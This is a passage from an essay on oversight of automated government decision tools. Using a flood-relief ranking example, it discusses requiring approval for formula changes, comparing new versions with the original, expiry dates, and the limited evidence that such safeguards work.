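An agency could also keep a written record of the tool's permitted uses and require new approval when someone changes its target variable, its weights or the population it covers. Changes to the formula should require approval as well as changes to the list, because the last two of the four amendments in the gradual version of the flood example left the list unchanged.

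Reviewers should also compare each new version with the original. If the government can protect only the top district, the second amendment replaces A with B, which results in 5.4 more expected deaths. The third and fourth amendments appear harmless when compared only with the version just before them, because B stays on top. Compared with the original rule, both still result in 5.4 more expected deaths.

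With an expiry date, a changed tool stops running unless the people who want to keep it justify renewing it, rather than continuing until somebody objects. The date should fall outside the flood season, and the agency needs an approved fallback, such as ranking by expected deaths, in case the renewal is late. Frequent renewals can become a formality, especially if the same officials request and approve them.

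Advice on such procedures is easier to find than evidence that they work. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) recommends that organisations identify possible unintended uses and misuses of their systems. Barrett and colleagues wrote it for a voluntary American framework, and chose recommendations that are clear, affordable and compatible with existing standards. These qualities make organisations more likely to follow the advice, but don't show that following it prevents harm. Barrett and colleagues note that courts and insurers may come to expect organisations to follow such guidance, which would give it some force.

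Canada's government assesses automated decision systems with a questionnaire about their social effects, complexity, data and procedural fairness. Tan and colleagues consider it comprehensive but criticise it for not examining the system itself in detail. An official could answer in good faith about the flood tool's effects without mentioning a minus sign in its formula. Tan and colleagues also argue that accountability needs a threat of consequences, and that internal standards work only if staff aren't rewarded for meeting goals that conflict with them. A manager whose bonus depends on cutting relief costs has a reason to approve a rule that puts expensive districts last.

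Two real cases fit that view, though neither was a controlled test, and they suggest that an approval requirement matters most when an outsider can enforce it. A judge could stop Arkansas's home-care formula because the state had not followed the procedure for adopting it. The US immigration agency rewrote its detention tool several times, apparently without needing approval from anyone outside the government.

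### Protecting the part that gets reused

The contribution ranking needs no model, so even a perfect block on retraining the river model would not change it. Henderson and colleagues met a milder version of this problem. When the biographies still contained "he" and "she", a model with random settings learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from only ten examples. The trained model offered little advantage for the researchers to remove until they replaced the pronouns.

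Task blocking is more useful when the new job depends on a model's skill, such as when officials want a language model to judge thousands of households from caseworkers' notes. For the flood tool, an agency with limited money would do better to spend it on a guaranteed minimum, control over who can link the records, and outside approval of changes to the formula. A government with enough support in parliament could still repeal all three, but it would have to do so in public.
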